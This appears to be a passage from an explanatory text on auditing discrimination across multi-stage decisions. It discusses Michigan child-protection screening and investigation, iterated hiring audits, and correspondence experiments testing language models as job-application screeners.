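Unwarranted disparity is therefore closer to disparate impact. Baron and colleagues point out that federal funding rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act held child protection agencies to that standard. The Justice Department has since rescinded parts of its Title VI regulations in a December 2025 rule, which The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights cites in *When Machines Discriminate*.

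### The missing outcome

H is unknown for every child the investigators remove, because nobody can observe what would have happened at home. For children who stay at home, Baron and colleagues use a new investigation within six months as a sign of further maltreatment.

The gap in the data is smaller than it seems. To find how often investigators remove children with H = 1, an analyst needs only one number per racial group that the records don't contain:

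Removal rate when H = 1 = 1 − (share left at home and re-investigated) ÷ (share with H = 1)

Suppose investigators see 1,000 children from one group and remove 40, and 150 of the remaining 960 have a new investigation. If 160 of the 1,000 had H = 1, investigators removed 10 of those 160, or about 6%, but if 170 had H = 1, they removed 20 of the 170, or about 12%. A small error in the group's average risk can therefore nearly double the estimated removal rate among children with H = 1.

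Baron and colleagues imagine a "supremely negligent" screener whose calls almost never end in foster care. Nearly all the children in those calls stay at home, so their outcomes can be observed. Because the hotline assigned calls more or less at random, these children are also representative of the whole group, and their re-investigation rate estimates the group's average risk.

Such a screener doesn't have to exist. The researchers plot each real screener's removal rate against the re-investigation rate among the children left at home, fit a line for each racial group, and extend it to a removal rate of zero. Many screeners have removal rates close to zero, so the line doesn't extend far, and fitting curves instead gives nearly the same answer. The researchers repeat the procedure with investigators to get the average risk among investigated children. The method comes from *Measuring Racial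 Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022), which used it to study judges in New York City.

In Michigan, white children are slightly more likely than Black children to have another investigation if they stay at home. The estimated risk is 14.1% for white children and 12.9% for Black children among all calls, and 17.5% and 15.5% among investigated children.

The method requires that screeners and investigators affect later maltreatment only by sending children to foster care. This is doubtful for investigators, who may refer parents to services or frighten them into behaving differently. Baron and colleagues therefore also calculated bounds that allow for such effects, which put the investigators' disparity between 0.9 and 1.5 percentage points. The lower bound would fall to zero only if contact with an investigator cut Black children's risk by about 5 points and raised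 white children's risk by about 5, which seems unlikely.

### The gaps at each stage

The table gives the estimated disparities between Black and white children, in percentage points. A dagger marks estimates that are not statistically significant.

| | All children | Re-investigated if left at home | Not re-investigated if left at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener passes on the call | +5.0 | +3.8 | +5.2 |
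| Investigator removes the child | +1.7 | +5.8 | +0.8† |
| Whole system, from call to foster care | +1.1 | +4.0 | +0.5† |

The 5-point gap at screening is 8% of the average screening rate. The 1.7-point gap at investigation is 50% of the average removal rate, and the 1.1-point gap for the whole system is 55% of the average rate for all calls. As in the example of stops, arrests and charges, the stages rank differently by percentage-point gap than by relative gap.

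Conventional regressions that adjust for recorded facts gave smaller gaps of 3.7 points at screening and 1 point at investigation. But comparing children with the same value of H doesn't remove the collider problem. If screeners refer calls about Black children for investigation on weaker evidence, the gap at investigation may understate how differently investigators treat the two groups.

Baron and colleagues found that the investigators' gap narrowed only from 1.7 to 1.6 points when they adjusted for the child's age and sex, the number of children in the home, the type of allegation and the alleged perpetrator. They also fitted a model of investigators' decisions and used it to attribute the gap mainly to racial bias, meaning either preferences or inaccurate beliefs. These results suggest disparate treatment, but the adjustment didn't include family income, and income differences are among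 the likeliest ways for a disparity to arise without anyone responding to race.

The gap is widest among children who would have had another investigation if left at home. The system placed 8.5% of these Black children in foster care, compared with 4.5% of the white children. Baron and colleagues suggest that the system may be failing white children by leaving them in dangerous homes. Earlier research by Gross and Baron found that foster care in Michigan improved school results and reduced later contact with the criminal justice system for children whose placement depended on which investigator they got. On a rough calculation, lowering Black children's removal rate to the white rate would widen the gap between Black and white adults' conviction rates by 10%. The calculation leaves out other effects, including how much parents value keeping their children.

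"Concentrated among high-risk cases" also refers to rates. About 86% of children in these calls would not have had another investigation, so even a half-point gap among them contributes substantially to the total. Based on the published figures, these children account for roughly two-fifths of the overall disparity, though this part of the estimate is imprecise.

A national follow-up by Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement*, found a similar pattern, with a gap about five times larger among high-risk children. The federal records cover only investigated cases, so that audit starts one stage later. The records also don't identify investigators, so the researchers had to bound the average risk with extreme assumptions about the removed children. The national gap shrank between 2008 and 2020, mainly because agencies placed fewer high-risk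 Black children in foster care.

### Dividing the gap between the stages

Baron and colleagues attribute between 13% and 19% of the overall disparity to screeners and the rest to investigators. The range comes mostly from a choice in the arithmetic, and would remain even with perfect data.

Of every 1,000 high-risk children of each race, screeners refer an estimated 633 Black children and 595 white children for investigation. Investigators then remove about 13.4% of the Black children and 7.6% of the white children referred to them. That puts about 85 Black children and 45 white children in foster care, a gap of 40.

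The screeners' contribution depends on what happens to the 38 extra Black children they pass on. If investigators removed them at the white rate of 7.6%, screening would account for about 3 of the 40 placements. At the Black rate of 13.4%, it would account for about 5. In symbols, for children with a given value of H, the two versions are:

Gap = (screening gap × white removal rate) + (removal gap × Black screening rate)

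Gap = (screening gap × Black removal rate) + (removal gap × white screening rate)

Both versions add up exactly. About 2 placements occur only because both stages have a disparity, and the first version assigns them to investigators while the second assigns them to screeners. The same kind of interaction made the direct and indirect effects overlap in the company example. Among high-risk children, the screeners' share is 7% in the first version and 13% in the second. Over all children, it rises to 12.5% and 18.6%, because among low-risk children the screeners' disparity is larger and the investigators' is much smaller.

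Each version also corresponds to a way of equalizing screening rates while leaving investigators' decisions unchanged. Raising the white screening rate to the Black rate would narrow the gap by the smaller amount, because investigators remove relatively few of the white children they see. Lowering the Black rate to the white rate would narrow it by the larger amount. Most of the disparity would remain under either reform, but an agency estimating a reform's effect needs to specify which one it means.

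### Starting where the agency's responsibility starts

Baron and colleagues start their audit when a call reaches the hotline. They recognise that the people who report families may discriminate, but leave this stage out because most reporters do not make decisions within the child protection system. The agency can retrain its screeners but not the neighbours who call.

NBER's *Racial Disparities in Foster Care Placement* describes an earlier version of the study that began at an even later stage and examined only the investigators. An agency relying on that version would have had no reason to look at its hotline.

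Starting an audit where an agency's responsibility begins makes sense if the purpose is to reform that agency, but it may leave out the stage that contributes most to the disparity. Across the United States, 53% of Black children and 28% of white children experience an investigation by age 18. Michigan's screeners referred 63% of calls about Black children and 58% of calls about white children for investigation. If other states are similar, screening explains only a small part of the national gap in investigations, and most of the gap must arise before screening, from differences in need, in reporting or in both.

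The answer also depends on which institution is being audited. About 57% of the calls came from teachers, doctors, police officers and others whose jobs require them to report suspected maltreatment. Many of these people work for public bodies, so an audit of the state as a whole would have good reason to include them. But the data are hard to find. Baron and colleagues note in later work that studying reporters would require information on children whom someone could have reported but didn't, much as studying police stops requires information on people the police didn't stop. They found similar disparities whether or not the caller was legally required to report. This suggests that no one kind of caller produces the result, but it can't show that callers treat families alike.

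Reporters also affect H, because a new investigation begins with a new call. If people report Black families more readily for the same behaviour, Black children will look riskier than they are. Baron and colleagues expect this to make their estimates of disparity too low, and they got similar results when they counted only new investigations that confirmed maltreatment. But biased reporting would also weaken the argument that higher removal rates protect Black children, since some of the children classed as high-risk would have been safe at home.

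### Race as the investigator records it

Investigators in Michigan can change a child's recorded race at any point in the investigation, so the entry may depend on a decision by the investigator. The original study dropped children recorded as multiracial or as another race. If investigators changed some entries after deciding what to do about the child, selecting on recorded race could introduce post-treatment bias.

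Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, checked the race investigators had recorded for children against school forms on which parents state their child's race. For 8 to 9% of Black and white children, the investigator had recorded a different race from the one the parents gave, in most cases multiracial or "other". These differences obscured around 24% of the disparity in removals.

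A February 2024 draft gives the figures behind the 24%. Using parents' answers about race, Baron and colleagues estimated a disparity of 8.3 points among high-risk investigated children. Children whose recorded race matched their parents' answer accounted for 6.2 points, and those recorded as multiracial or another race for 2.0. The total has a standard error of 3.7 points, so the percentage is rough. There was little sign that investigators were relabelling risky Black children to hide discrimination, since the Black children they recorded differently were slightly less likely to be investigated again than other Black children.

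An audit of disparate treatment would ideally use a record of how the investigator perceived the child's race when they first met, before the investigator decided anything. An investigator who sincerely perceives a child as multiracial acts on that perception, whatever the parents put on the school form, so the parents' answer isn't automatically the better measure.

### Correcting a later stage for an earlier one

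In the same draft, Baron and colleagues examine whether software could eliminate the disparity. They trained separate models for Black and white children to predict the chance of another investigation, using facts such as the allegation, the child's age and the family's history with the agency. The software would recommend removal when the predicted risk exceeded a threshold. They set each group's threshold to match investigators' current removal rate, which was 24.2% for Black children and 29.9% for white children. With these thresholds, the gap in removals among high-risk investigated children would be about 4 percentage points, compared with 5.8 under human investigators.

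Lowering the white threshold to 28.6% would close that gap, because the software would recommend removal for about 7% of the investigated high-risk children of each race. An audit that started at the investigation would then find no unwarranted disparity. But screeners would still refer 633 of every 1,000 high-risk Black children and 595 of every 1,000 high-risk white children for investigation, so about 44 Black children and 42 white children would enter foster care.

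The software has to overcorrect to equalise the whole system. Setting the white threshold at 28.0% raises the removal rate for investigated high-risk white children to about 7.5%, which gives roughly 44 placements for each race. An audit of the software alone would then find an unwarranted disparity against white children, but removing that disparity would bring back the one in the whole system.

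The exact thresholds are uncertain. In conference slides from March 2024, Baron and colleagues lower the white threshold by 5.7 points to correct the investigation stage and by a further 2.3 to offset screening. In the draft, the figures are 1.3 and 0.6. In both versions, offsetting screening makes the correction 40 to 50% larger.

This policy would also fail a test for disparate treatment. Under any of these settings, the software would recommend removing a Black child with a predicted risk of 26% and leaving a white child with the same predicted risk at home. An auditor who switched the race marker in a file would change both the model that scores the child and the threshold for removal. The software can therefore eliminate unwarranted disparity while treating individual children differently because of race.

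An agency can't lower the threshold only for children who are in danger, because it doesn't know who they are. Lowering the threshold for white children would also send some to foster care who would have been safe at home. Baron and colleagues say the effects of foster care on these children are less clear, so they draw no firm conclusion about whether the policy would do more good than harm.

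## Hiring in two rounds: an experiment that includes the earlier stage

Baron and colleagues relied on the way Michigan already assigns its screeners and investigators. An auditor of hiring can often run an experiment instead. The usual method is a *correspondence experiment*, in which the auditor sends employers fictitious applications that are identical except for names that suggest different groups. But it normally covers only one decision. If every CV in the test lists two years of work, the test can't detect whether employers had given Black applicants fewer chances to get that experience.

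In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) propose the *iterated audit*, a design that includes the earlier decision. They tried it in two field experiments. The estimates below come from the article's October 2024 draft (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024).

### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

The framework starts from the decision under study, such as hiring for a second job. Let F be the file the employer sees, and let Y(w, F) and Y(b, F) be the decisions the employer would make on that file if they perceived the applicant as white or Black, respectively. R is the applicant's group. Q, the *reference qualification*, is whatever the auditor treats as making two people equal before the process begins.

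*Direct discrimination* is a different decision on the same file:

Direct = Y(w, F) − Y(b, F)

*Total discrimination* is the gap between people who began with the same qualification q, whatever their files look like by the end:

Total = E[Y(w, F) | R = w, Q = q] − E[Y(b, F) | R = b, Q = q]

*Systemic discrimination* is the part that arises because earlier deciders gave the groups different files. To isolate it, the auditor applies one group's rule to both groups' files:

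Systemic = E[Y(b, F) | R = w, Q = q] − E[Y(b, F) | R = b, Q = q]

The total equals this systemic part plus direct discrimination averaged over the white applicants' files. An auditor who instead applies the white rule to both groups has to average direct discrimination over the Black applicants' files. These formulas all subtract the value for Black applicants from the value for white applicants, so a loss for Black applicants is positive here and negative in the earlier formula for TE.

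The company example shows how much the choice of rule matters. The table lists how many of 100 candidates would reach the shortlist under each combination of rules, in the variant where both the filter and the ranking model are biased against group B.

| | Ranking model uses group A's rule | Ranking model uses group B's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Filter treats files as group A's | 30 | 24 |
| Filter treats files as group B's | 25 | 22 |

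With the managers' rating as the reference qualification, total discrimination is 30 minus 22, or 8 points. It splits into 6 direct and 2 systemic points if the auditor uses group B's rule for the systemic part, or 3 direct and 5 systemic with group A's rule. The child-protection decomposition had the same ambiguity. Bohren and colleagues also offer the average of the two versions, which here gives 4.5 and 3.5, but averaging doesn't make either version more correct.

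### The reference qualification as a starting point

Bohren and colleagues illustrate the choice of Q with an invented case of bowel cancer screening. A nurse takes each patient's medical history and writes a file. A physician reads the file, talks to the patient and decides whether to recommend screening. Three economists study whether race affects the recommendation.

| | What the Black and white patients have in common | Finding |
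|---|---|---|
| Economist 1 | The nurse's file and what they tell the physician | Some discrimination against white patients |
| Economist 2 | What they tell the nurse and the physician | Slight discrimination against Black patients |
| Economist 3 | Whether they have cancer | Much larger disparity against Black patients |

The nurses describe white patients' family histories in more serious language. The physician partly corrects for this by screening white patients less often than Black patients with the same file, which is all Economist 1 sees. Economist 2 also captures the nurses' bias. Economist 3 captures an older disparity, in which Black patients know less about their relatives' cancers because their families have had less contact with doctors.

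All three findings are correct. Economists 1 and 2 both audit for disparate treatment, but one starts at the physician and the other at the nurse. Economist 3 compares different people with the same disease, so the result is an unwarranted disparity like the one Baron and colleagues measured.

Choosing Q is therefore a more general version of choosing a starting point. If Q is the file the last decision-maker sees, total discrimination equals direct discrimination. At the other extreme, Q can be a constant, as an early version of the paper, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), points out. Everyone then counts as equally qualified, and the whole gap between the groups counts as discrimination. In Griggs, Duke Power required a high school diploma for transfers within the company. An auditor would have found no disparity among employees with the same schooling, but would have found one among employees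 equally able to do the job.

The choice of starting point also determines which harms the auditor can find. If a worker misses out on a first job and so never learns a skill, an auditor who compares people with equal skills today will leave out that loss. Bohren and colleagues call this *technological* systemic discrimination because it changes what people can do, while *informational* systemic discrimination changes only how well their files reflect what they can do.

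An audit can also include decisions that come later. A defence lawyer who expects a discriminatory jury may advise a Black client to accept a worse plea deal, so an audit of plea deals could include the jury.

### How the three quantities relate to TE and CDE

Total discrimination equals the total effect when people with the same Q would fare equally well on average if every decider gave them the same group marker. An auditor who writes the applications can ensure this. With real applicants, it is an assumption much like subset ignorability. If Q is the applicants' true productivity, the two quantities can differ even with perfect data, because equally productive people may have different records for reasons unrelated to how anyone perceived them.

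Direct discrimination on a single file is a controlled direct effect, with the earlier stage's result held fixed at what the file shows. In the company example, the average direct discrimination of 6 points is Pearl's natural direct effect, and the systemic discrimination of 5 points is his natural indirect effect. The two overlap by 3 points. Bohren and colleagues' formulas never use the two figures together, so they don't count the overlap twice.

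With a filter, CDE(0) is always zero. In two-round hiring, however, someone who fails to get a first job can still apply for a second, but with a thinner CV. CDE(0) is then the racial gap among applicants without experience, and it may be the largest gap in the whole process.

### How an iterated audit works

The auditor first sends out matched applications to measure how unequally the earlier decision treats the groups. The results show how the histories of two initially identical people would come to differ. The auditor then puts those histories into new applications and tests how later employers respond.

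The second test is necessary because the overall gap isn't just the sum of the gaps at the two stages. Employers who hire interns might discriminate only slightly, but if later employers insist on an internship, that small gap can become a large one. Or later employers might know about the early discrimination and give less weight to internships, in which case even a large early gap might hardly matter.

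Bohren and colleagues describe two versions. In the *constructive* version, the auditor separately measures how the first decision changes the file and how each kind of file fares later, then combines the numbers. This works when the change to the file is simple, such as one added job. In the *experimental* version, the auditor generates whole files of the kind each group would receive and shows them to the later deciders. This suits text, where nobody can list every difference that might matter, but it gives less insight into why the later deciders respond as they do.

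### Jobs at car-parts shops and dealerships

The first experiment used the constructive version. The researchers applied for entry-level sales jobs at five national automotive companies, including AutoZone and AutoNation. Earlier research had found an especially large racial gap in callbacks in this sector. Each vacancy received four applications over three days, two with distinctively white names and two with distinctively Black names. One application in each pair listed six months to two years in a previous job at a similar local business. The analysis covers 1,001 applications.

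| Callback rate | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

Experience raised the callback rate by about 5 percentage points for white applicants and 14 for Black applicants. A correspondence experiment that used only experienced applicants would have found the 4-point gap between them and missed the larger barrier to getting experience. However, the narrowing of the gap with experience is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

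To estimate job offers from callbacks, the researchers surveyed 107 hiring managers in the industry, who put the share of callbacks that lead to an offer at 55% for applicants without experience and 71% for those with it. They also counted local openings, with a median of 8, because a person can apply for more than one job.

A simplified calculation with these figures shows why the number of openings matters. Suppose inexperienced applicants apply for every local opening and each employer decides independently.

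| Openings | White applicants who get a first job | Black applicants who get a first job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 7% | 7 points |
| 8 | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| 18 | 93% | 74% | 19 points |
| 50 | 100% | 98% | 2 points |

Hardly anyone gains experience when there is one opening, and nearly everyone does when there are 50. The groups' histories differ most between these extremes, so Bohren and colleagues suggest aiming policies against entry-level discrimination at medium-sized markets.

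Suppose everyone in the eight-opening market applies for one more job. White applicants would get it 19.7% of the time and Black applicants 12.7%, a total gap of 7 points. Depending on the rule used, 2 or 3 of those points (28% to 43% of the gap) are systemic. The 2024 draft puts the systemic share at nearly half in a market of median size. It doesn't give the formula for this figure, which must depend on assumptions like the ones above.

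The survey may also have missed some discrimination. The managers reported little difference between Black and white applicants' chances after a callback, but the survey asked each manager about both races, which gave them an obvious reason to answer similarly. *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination*, a review of 12 studies that followed applications as far as the job offer, contradicts their answers. If managers also discriminate after the callback, the gap in experience is wider than the callback rates imply.

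### Letters of recommendation

The second experiment used the experimental version to study sex discrimination in technical jobs. A real letter describes a real person, so a difference between men's and women's letters might reflect a difference between the candidates. The researchers therefore had ChatGPT write letters for fictitious engineers and computer scientists, giving it identical CVs with male or female names. They then assembled three sets of applications:

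| Set | Name on the application | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| A | Male | Written for a man |
| B | Female | Written for a man, with the name and pronouns changed |
| C | Female | Written for a woman |

Each of the 296 participating hiring managers rated four candidates, giving the likelihood that they would recommend each one for the next stage and the hourly wage they would expect to pay. The managers had an incentive to answer honestly because the researchers promised to use their ratings to match them with real job seekers.

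Total discrimination is the difference between men with men's letters (A) and women with women's letters (C). The women scored lower by 28.6% of a standard deviation on hiring likelihood and 31.4% of a standard deviation on wages, and the men's wages were 21% higher. Direct discrimination is the difference between A and women with men's letters (B). It was small and not statistically significant, and for wages it slightly favoured women. The letters alone account for the difference between B and C, which was 26.6% of a standard deviation for hiring and 42.7% for wages.

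The researchers also checked whether a simpler method would have found this. They scored the letters on qualities that earlier research had linked to gender, such as references to ability and leadership, but adjusting for these scores left the gap between A and C almost unchanged. An auditor who had measured only those qualities might have wrongly concluded that the letters didn't matter.

The main weakness is the small number of original letters. The researchers began with one example for each of four candidates, confirmed that the men's examples were more positive and emphasized initiative more, and then asked for 25 similar letters per candidate. The experiment is good evidence that differences like these can keep women from getting jobs and lower their pay. It is much weaker evidence of how often a letter writer, human or software, produces differences this large, and some of the effect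 may come from quirks of the four originals.

Studies of real letters do find gender differences. Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda, in *Gender Differences in Reference Letters*, examined 12,000 letters for candidates for junior academic posts in economics. Writers more often described women in "grindstone" terms, which emphasise hard work, and at times praised their ability less. An abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Letters of recommendation* (2024) covers 6,400 letters in economics and finance and reports that writers were less likely to recommend women to top departments, even after adjusting for other features of the letters. Because the letters for women and men describe different people, neither result shows that the writers were responding to gender itself.

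### Whether later employers correct for earlier bias

In principle, an employer who knows that Black applicants had fewer chances to gain experience can take that into account. Bohren and colleagues tested this in an earlier iterated audit, reported in a December 2023 revision of their working paper. They gave fictitious applicants work histories based on a study by Devah Pager, which had found that Black applicants for entry-level jobs got much less far than equally qualified white ones. They also told the hiring managers about Pager's findings and how the histories had come to differ. According to the registry entry, *Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit* (Imas, 2023), 208 managers took part. Total discrimination was still about 20% of a standard deviation, and most of it was systemic.

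Some earlier discrimination is harder to correct for because it leaves the employer with less information. In an online experiment in the 2024 draft, recruiters saw workers' scores on a first task and chose whom to hire. A separate group of 501 hiring managers then saw a worker's score only if a recruiter had hired that worker. Men and women performed equally well, but the recruiters hired men 28 percentage points more often.

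Among workers with high scores, the managers hired men 24 percentage points more often than women. Of this gap, 15 points were direct. The other 9 were systemic and arose because the managers often didn't see how well the women had done. Among workers with low scores, the systemic part was −4 points, since a missing score is better than a bad one, though this estimate could easily be due to chance. An average over all workers would hide most of this pattern.

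### How far the results extend

The car-parts experiment covers one kind of job at five companies, in a sector chosen because discrimination there seemed severe, so gaps elsewhere may be quite different. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 advertisements for new graduates and found that callback gaps varied systematically with the job's tasks. In their model, employers discriminate more when a hiring decision depends more on subjective judgement than on things they can verify. The value of experience probably varies between jobs too, and an iterated audit's result depends on both this value and the callback gaps. The design should apply to other settings better than the estimate that half the discrimination is systemic.

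A more basic objection is that people may have had unequal opportunities to gain the reference qualification. Every applicant in the car-parts experiment had finished high school and taken a car-repair workshop. Treating Black and white applicants with that background as equals ignores whatever made it harder for some people to acquire it. Onuchic (2023) notes in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* that researchers often have to specify in what ways people must be equal to merit equal treatment.

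An auditor can respond by moving the reference point back, but this eventually brings in differences that many people wouldn't call discrimination. Bohren and colleagues mention workers who choose flexible hours or don't ask for a raise. If upbringing shaped those choices, the framework allows an auditor to include them as a stage in the process or leave them out.

Expected discrimination causes a similar problem. In another experiment from the 2023 revision, two companies paid participants according to a noisy measure of their effort. One company paid members of one group less for the same effort. Members of that group expected this and worked less hard, so they also earned less from the other company, even though it treated everyone alike. An auditor of that company would find no discrimination when comparing people who had made equal effort, but would find discrimination when comparing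 people as they entered the experiment.

The objection therefore doesn't invalidate the measurement, but "total" discrimination is total only relative to a chosen reference point, and an estimate is close to meaningless without one.

### Running the design on a chain of software

This design is much easier to carry out with software, because an auditor can run each component as often as necessary. Suppose the company replaces its filter with a language model that writes a summary of each employee's record, and the ranking model scores the summaries. The auditor takes a sample of records, makes two copies of each, one with group A's marker and one with group B's, and has the language model summarise every copy several times.

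The auditor then gives each summary to the ranking model twice, once with each marker, which produces four average scores like the four numbers in the company table. The letter experiment had only three of the four because no male applicant received a letter written for a woman. It could therefore split total discrimination in only one way. With all four, the auditor can report both splits and measure how far the two components compound each other's effects. Swapping names only in the files that reach the ranking model would measure only the direct part of the discrimination.

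To change the marker in a finished summary, the auditor has to change names and pronouns but leave the descriptions alone, because a phrase such as "diligent" in place of "self-driven" may be the bias that the summarising model introduced. The sample should also include many records, each summarised afresh, so that the result doesn't depend on a few original texts, as it may have in the letter experiment.

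If the first component rejects people outright, the auditor should count each rejected file as a failure, rather than drop it, when measuring the total effect. If the company later retrains either component on its own past decisions, the auditor would have to repeat the retraining with each set of decisions to include the effect of retraining.

The managers' appraisals are still outside the experiment. An auditor can change the marker on a record and run the software again, but can't make a manager reconsider five years of someone's work. The reference qualification in this audit is the record as the managers left it, so any bias in the appraisals counts as a difference in qualification.

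## Screening job applications: the model and the hiring service around it

Many audits of hiring software start with a finished application. The auditor changes the name on it and checks whether the model's score changes, taking everything that happened earlier as given, including how the application reached the model. These tests are easy to run, so many results are now available. Audits of the whole service around a model, where people write the search terms and choose among the candidates it returns, are much rarer.

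### Changing the name and keeping the rest

A large language model can read a whole application and score it without any training on the employer's past decisions. To test one with a correspondence experiment, an auditor makes several copies of each file and gives each copy a name and pronouns that suggest a different group. With n files, the estimated effect is:

Effect = (1/n) × Σᵢ [Y(b, fᵢ) − Y(w, fᵢ)]

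Here fᵢ is everything in file i except the group signal, and Y is the model's score. The same fᵢ appears in both terms, so differences between applicants cancel out and the auditor doesn't have to assume subset ignorability.

The result is a controlled direct effect and, if the files come from real applicants, also the second-stage effect for that pool. It leaves out any earlier discrimination that shaped the files. An auditor would need an iterated audit to include that discrimination.

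The swap also has to change only the group the model infers for the applicant. This is hard because a name can suggest social class as well as race, and a file that mentions the applicant's husband or a historically Black college may contradict the new name.

### Eight early models and 801 teaching applications

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Gaebler and Goel had also worked on the study of prosecutors. The models are long out of date, so the results are mostly of historical interest, but the design is still a good example of how to run such a test.

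The researchers used a public records request to get applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, and kept the 801 that included both a CV and recorded interview answers. Two-thirds of the applicants were women, 45% were Black and 39% were white. As far as they knew, the district didn't use algorithms to evaluate applicants, so they built a screening system themselves. They gave a model the job requirements, the CV and a transcript of the interview, and prompted it for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

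They first had GPT-3.5 rate the original files and compared how many people in each group would pass. Which group did better depended on the pass mark. If only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants. With a pass mark of 4, white applicants did better, and with a pass mark of 3, the groups were nearly equal. The estimates were all imprecise, and they couldn't be used to separate bias in the model from real differences between the applicants.

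For the experiment, they made eight copies of each file, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They chose names from North Carolina's voter records that strongly suggest a group. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, picked at random, and removed mentions of spouses, children and ethnic background. To check that the swap worked, they asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. The answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases, though some weaker models often gave no usable answer.

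The models rated women moderately higher than men with the same file. They generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones, with smaller differences for Mistral's models. The researchers ran further checks only on GPT-3.5. The pattern held when they reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, told the model to follow federal guidelines on discrimination, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. In the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues suggest that the cause may be post-training, the later phase in which developers adjust a model's behaviour, partly to correct biases, but they didn't test this.

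### Why removing names changed so little

To try to avoid the problem, an employer can *blind* the model by deleting names, pronouns and other obvious signs of group before it reads the file. When Gaebler and colleagues did this with the original applications, the model's individual ratings changed, but the ratios between the groups' pass rates barely changed.

One possible reason is that the model could still infer applicants' race and gender from the blinded files. The researchers trained a simple classifier on those files, and it predicted both quite accurately, though less well than from the full files. For example, an applicant may have held a job that mostly women do, or speak a dialect that most listeners associate with one ethnic group.

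But this classifier was separate from the model that rated the applicants, so it shows that the information was still in the files, not that the rating model used it. The groups' files may also have differed in ways that matter for teaching, in which case the ratios would have stayed the same even if the model did not infer which group each applicant belonged to. And with only 801 applicants, a small change in the ratios would have been hard to detect.

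If blinding removes the name before a system scores an application, a test that swaps only names will show exactly zero difference, even if the system marks people down for their dialect. Gaebler and colleagues therefore describe the correspondence experiment as typically a conservative measure of disparate impact. The experiment can also miss label bias, a gap between what a model is trained to predict and what it is meant to measure, when that bias acts through parts of the application other than the name.

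An auditor can neutralise more of the file, but has to decide where to stop. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, divides each record into "merit" features, such as education and working hours, and features that reveal a protected group. The method sets the second kind to the favoured group's values and rescores the record. Correcting the changed decisions substantially narrowed the gap between groups but didn't close it, because the merit features also carried information about group. Barach is promoting a tool built on this method and tested the method on census and criminal-justice data instead of job applications, but the same difficulty is likely to arise in hiring. Whether to hold education fixed depends on whether the audit starts before or after the applicant got it.

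### Fourteen models and 24,024 matched pairs

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report a much larger experiment on models released between 2023 and 2026. They wrote four pairs of fictitious candidates for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model read one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to a telephone interview. A second set of 48,048 pairs, used with all but one of the models, compared men with women.

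The table shows six of the fourteen models. The gaps are in percentage points, and a positive number means the model favours white or male names. A dagger marks gaps that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female | Black–white pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35† | −5.80 | 9.5% |
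| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16† | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14† | +0.11† | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |

GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by slightly more than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones. Ten of the twelve later models in the second test favoured women.

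Gao and colleagues see this as a reversal between generations of models, and suggest post-training as the cause. The evidence for a change after 2023 is weaker than fourteen models might suggest, because only one of them is from the older generation. Gaebler and colleagues had also tested a version of GPT-3.5, and found that it favoured women and minority applicants. The two teams may have used different versions, but they also set different tasks. Gaebler and colleagues asked for a rating of a long, real application for a teaching job, while Gao and colleagues asked for one word about a short, invented profile. At least part of the reversal could therefore come from the task.

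The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, shows differences within pairs that the average gaps hide. GPT-oss-120b had almost no average gap, yet it accepted one candidate and rejected the other in nearly 12% of pairs. The Black candidate was accepted in about half of these pairs and the white candidate in the other half. If discrimination is defined as Y(w) ≠ Y(b), each of these pairs appears to be a case of it. But changing one white name to another might also change a borderline decision. Without comparing pairs of white names, an auditor can't tell how many of the differences are due to race and how many to the particular names used.

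### When the audit's own design affects the result

Some real screening systems rate each applicant separately, some give a yes or no answer, and some rank several applicants side by side. An earlier study of charitable aid found that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of those applicants when ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same shift happens in hiring, lending and medical triage.

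The study used twelve base profiles in each field and paired each with 40 names, ten for each of four racial groups. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the profiles, made yes-or-no decisions on them, and ranked them in sets of four. This took 40,726 requests.

The reversal didn't appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The hiring results for Black names compared with white names were:

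| Form of the question | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Rank among four candidates | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to +0.060 |

The ranking figure includes extra data that Vohra and Ravikiran collected after seeing the first estimate. It rules out a penalty as large as the biggest one in the aid study, but only for hiring, because the ranking tests in lending and triage were too imprecise.

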